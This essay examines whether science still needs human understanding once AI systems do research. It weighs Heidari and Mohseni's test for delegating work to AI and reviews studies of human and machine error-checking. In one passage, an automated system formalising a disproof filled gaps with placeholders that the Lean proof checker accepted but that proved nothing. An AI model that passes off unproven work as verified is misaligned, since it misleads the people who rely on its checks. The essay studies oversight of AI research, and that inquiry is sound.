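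When someone much stronger solves a field's problems, others may leave it, as Thurston saw early in his career. He proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it, because they thought he was solving everything worth solving. Thurston believed that interesting questions remained. He concluded that he had given people answers when they most wanted to understand the subject for themselves, though he admitted that they also wanted credit for theorems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he spent more time explaining his way of thinking, and many others joined in. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, tells a similar story about finite group theory, which lost much of its following after mathematicians announced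 the classification of the finite simple groups in 1983, even though rich questions remained.

Calegari's favourite example is Roger Apéry's 1978 proof that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, is irrational, which means that no fraction equals it exactly. He writes that the proof has inspired him for more than 30 years. He cares little about its conclusion, which he regards as a shadow of a deeper problem, but the argument contains hints of a connection, not yet fully explained, between two parts of mathematics.

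## Why a society might still need people who understand

Calegari's delight in Apéry's proof is a reason for him to want understanding, but not much of a reason for a government to fund it. A town where nobody understood electricity could still have safe houses if a machine repaired every fault. Heidari and Mohseni make the fullest case that such a society would have lost something important.

They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus or a checkable proof of an old conjecture, but it doesn't explain why its answers are right, and people may be unable to work that out. They think people should use the answers, but nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. They assume that AI already does the main work of science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people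 do, so that their argument will still hold as AI improves. They don't assume that AI shares human values.

### What a community would have to keep

Heidari and Mohseni hold that durable collective human understanding is an indispensable aim of science. They define this as a shared grasp, among a community of human inquirers, of how and why the world works. Members show it by explaining, predicting and contesting claims, and they sustain it by passing these abilities on to newcomers. Nobody has to grasp everything, as long as somebody understands each part. For example, one person may know how a worn cable starts a fire and another why insulation wears out.

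They give three reasons why human understanding matters. Understanding is valuable in itself, as an achievement. It lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of its machines. And it allows collective self-determination, because people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. Here they draw on *After Science* (2025) by Evans and Duede, who point out that AI may increasingly give people control over nature without understanding.

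This leads them to a two-part test for handing research over to AI. First, researchers should delegate a task only if the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

The test permits machines to do a good deal of research work. They can find and screen studies for a review of a well-organised literature, because most of the understanding lies in putting the studies together. They can also do most of the checking of results that researchers already understand. But an anthropologist who sent a machine to live with a community would change the research itself, because her relationship with the people is the method. Nobody can observe whether a scientist interpreted her data before she asked an AI, so the proposal relies on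 examinations and replies to reviewers, where she has to answer for her work. Heidari discloses that she adopted Claude's suggested wording for both the definition and the test with minor changes, but she can still be asked to defend it.

The two also distinguish verified findings, which people have checked by accepted methods, from understood ones, which members of the community can also explain, defend and challenge. The Riemann hypothesis became a verified finding the day after Alpöge released his proof, but mathematicians are still working to make it an understood one. Researchers would state in their papers which kind of finding they report and whether their arguments rely on anything that nobody understands. Funders would pay people to explain verified findings, starting with those that would cause serious harm if they were wrong and those on which many others depend.

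### Lives lost to slower research

If a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, and a requirement that people understand the research delays it by two years, 20,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules cover what scientists record as understood, not what doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still use lithium this way. *Starting at Go*, an article about protein structure prediction, notes that X-rays transformed medicine long before quantum mechanics explained them.

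This answer works well for a treatment that already exists, but less well for the research that produces one. The test requires people to choose the hypotheses and make the final interpretation of the results, so if machines do both better, waiting for people takes time. Heidari and Mohseni therefore allow an exception when the stakes are exceptional. The people affected, or their representatives, may use a democratic process to suspend the requirement of understanding, if they disclose this and give the results priority for later study. In an epidemic, such a process might be too slow unless a society had agreed on the conditions beforehand. Cancer kills millions of people every year, so it is hard to see when the stakes would not be exceptional. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that resources spent on explaining a treatment that works can't go towards finding a new one.

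Doctors who used anaesthesia and lithium did have some understanding of them, though. Anaesthetists didn't know how their drugs made people unconscious, but they knew a lot about doses and could tell when a patient had stopped breathing.

The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and scurvy largely disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Nobody knew about vitamins yet, and many people thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, so the change seemed harmless. Scurvy later returned on polar expeditions, and some doctors stopped believing that citrus juice prevented it. If the navy had known why lemons worked, it could have seen the danger. But a reliable machine could have warned it too, so the example supports the need for human understanding only if machines sometimes fail or people don't know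 what to ask them.

### Experts, machine colleagues and lost skills

Hardwig argued that people are often right to rely on experts whose reasons they can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni accept this, but point out that when a patient relies on a surgeon, the surgeon understands the operation, and others can question her and hold her responsible. When nobody understands a machine's result, there is a gap in what the community understands. They are right about this difference, but it doesn't establish that the gap does any harm.

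AI systems that can explain and criticise scientific claims might count as members of the scientific community. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a machine's understanding would still not be human understanding, and that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. The first claim is true by definition, but the second is doubtful, because a doctor's understanding serves patients who don't share it. They argue more convincingly that people need some independent way to check that the machine is accurate and serves their interests, and that people need to be able to decide for themselves what to do. They leave open whether future machines could be held responsible as human scientists are.

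Another objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists couldn't derive the theory behind their own instruments, and most researchers leave their statistical calculations to software. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when individuals gave up such tasks in the past, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can also take over the judging. Even in Appel and Haken's computer proof, people had designed the strategy and understood the program.

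People may also lose skills without anyone deciding they should. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs. They also had not saved much time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar decline in what people can do unaided. Both results concern individuals, and a community could keep a skill that many of its members had lost.

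### What a human check adds

The argument that people are needed to catch errors is the most practical of the three, but also the hardest to defend assuming machines are better at science. If machines are also better at finding mistakes, it isn't obvious what a human check would add.

Suppose machines produce 10,000 findings a year, of which 100 are wrong, and machine checkers catch 90 of the wrong ones. People then review the other 9,910. What matters is

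P(people catch a mistake | machines missed it)

If machines catch 90 of 100 mistakes and people catch 30% of the remaining ten, people catch three more. If people catch none of those ten, they add no safety, even if they would have found most of the 90 by themselves. Reviewers can therefore add safety even if they are worse than the machines overall, as long as they catch some mistakes that the machines miss.

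False alarms matter as well. If people also object to 5% of the 9,900 correct findings, they raise 495 mistaken objections along with the three sound ones. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. People long ignored Mendel's laws of inheritance because the laws did not fit their existing ideas, and correct machine discoveries might similarly look like nonsense to human experts. Understanding is more useful here than suspicion alone, because a reviewer who understands a finding can often point to the faulty step or propose a measurement that would expose it. Others can then check her objection with little effort, which they could not do if she said only that the result seemed strange.

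Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, works through a case from laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI system spots 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). The 6% figure is a projection, not a measurement, and it depends on the researcher continuing to look for hazards herself. If she defers to the system, she will miss 30%, more than the 20% she would miss alone.

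There is decent evidence that machines tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in three language models' forecasts on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Two studies from 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models have more similar errors. These models are now old, but the trend is worrying for anyone who plans to have machines check machines. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that if one kind of model proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and checks the results, there may be no independent check to catch a shared bias. The mistaken result may then enter the next model's training data.

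AI systems catch some of each other's oversights, so Jeannot's picture is too bleak in one respect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. It would be useful to know whether psychologists would have noticed these deletions, since someone who has run such studies might expect to see the missing information.

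It is less clear whether people differ from machines in the right way. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists rated 60.0% of the criticisms by the AI model GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human raised 25.8%, so by this measure people differed from AI reviewers about as much as from each other. By a separate measure, the overlap was 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human reviewers.

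This gives limited support to the case for human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people averaged about nine, so the AI reviewers may have left out problems they had detected. Criticisms that only people made would also not necessarily have prevented serious errors. Machines also find mistakes that people overlooked. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them.

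A better test would start with machine-made findings, some of them known to be wrong, and remove every mistake that the best machine checkers could catch. Researchers would then mix the remaining mistakes with sound findings and give them to people who understand the field, people who have only read a summary, and one more machine. If the people who understand the field caught mistakes that the others missed, without too many false alarms, their understanding would be adding safety. If they caught no more than the extra machine, the money would be better spent on machines. Researchers would need to repeat the test as machines improve, because the answer may change. They would also have to hide the machine's verdict from reviewers until they had made their own judgments, since people tend to agree with a verdict they have seen. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that a human check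 is limited by how well the reviewer can tell when the system is reliable.

People may be useful in a crisis even if they never catch a machine's error. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that people will lose the know-how to maintain their civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". If the machines stopped, people who could do the work without their help would be valuable. They would need practice, but they wouldn't need to be able to see what machines miss.

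### If machines prove reliable

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann holds that relying on an opaque system requires compelling evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who gathered that evidence properly. Scientists rely on AlphaFold in much this way. *Scientific slop* notes that they have cited it nearly 50,000 times, and that no ethics panel asked whether predicting protein structures should remain a human task.

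Even where people can measure the results, they still need some understanding, because somebody has to know how to measure a protein and what would count as a fair test, though the subject they need to understand changes. In mathematics, a proof checker can do even more of the work, but people still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes an attempt to formalise an AI system's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points a unit distance apart. The library of the proof checker, Lean, lacked some of the necessary number theory, so the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing.

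If people could confirm by such means that machines were accurate and pursued human ends, there would be little need for humans to check for errors. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this reason would then carry less weight, but say that the other two would carry as much as before. One of those is the value of understanding in itself. That is a reason to let people study the world, and perhaps to subsidise them, but it is harder to see how it could justify delaying cures.

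The remaining possible reason is self-determination. Suppose a reliable machine recommends a dam and predicts how it would affect floods, fish and rents. Residents can argue about whether the flood protection is worth the loss of fish without knowing any hydraulics, just as patients can refuse treatments without knowing any pharmacology. So the claim that people can't contest what they don't understand seems too strong. They need to understand the choices and their consequences, but not always the mechanism.

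People need to choose the research agenda themselves. Heidari and Mohseni consider a machine that has perfect information about everyone's values and could pick the agenda people would choose. They compare this to predicting an election with certainty. Announcing the predicted winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who deliberate and vote. They add that deliberation changes what people value, so there may be no settled answer for the machine to predict.

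Even when humans make the decisions, few of them may take part. Jeannot criticises the US government's Genesis Mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by using AI agents, for leaving out climate science. A small group of politicians and companies made that choice. Residents who want to challenge such a decision, or to ask for an option the machine didn't list, will need somebody who knows the subject well enough to see what is missing and who doesn't work for the decision-makers.

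### How many people, and how well

How many people need to understand a subject depends on what a society wants from them. To catch errors, a few may be enough if they understand the subject deeply and think independently. If each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of catching a given mistake, at least one of them will catch it about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all learned the subject from the same AI tutor, they may all miss the same mistakes, and five reviewers could catch little more than one would.

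To keep things running without machines, a society needs enough people who can do the essential work, and they need skill more than theory. In the first week without them, engineers who can run a water plant by hand would matter more than a chemist who knows why chlorine kills bacteria. For self-government, most citizens would have to understand what is at stake in a decision, and each side in a dispute would need access to a few people who understand more.

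This doesn't require people to understand every finding, which would be hopeless when a company can release more than 700 papers in a month. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that each field decide how large a gap it will accept between what it has verified and what it understands. A mistaken theorem can wait if nothing depends on it, but people probably shouldn't put off explaining a method for controlling the electricity grid.

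Maintaining even a small group of specialists takes a lot of training. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) estimates that a mathematician takes ten to fifteen years to train. Suppose a field needs 20 specialists who each work for 30 years. It has to replace one every 18 months, so if training takes 12 years, about eight people must be in training at any time, and more if some drop out. If the field stops all training and resumes it 15 years later, ten specialists will be left. Only two will still be there to teach when the first new one qualifies, in the 27th year.

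Pressure to stop training people in a field may come well before anyone has decided that the field is unnecessary. Jeannot expects universities to hire fewer doctoral students if an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years. Universities also have other money problems. According to Park, George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026 because it could afford to support only those it already had. Park wants governments to fund independent offices that audit machine reasoning, and mathematical institutes to offer paid posts for people whose job is to understand important machine proofs. People in these posts would have to produce explanations rather than new results.
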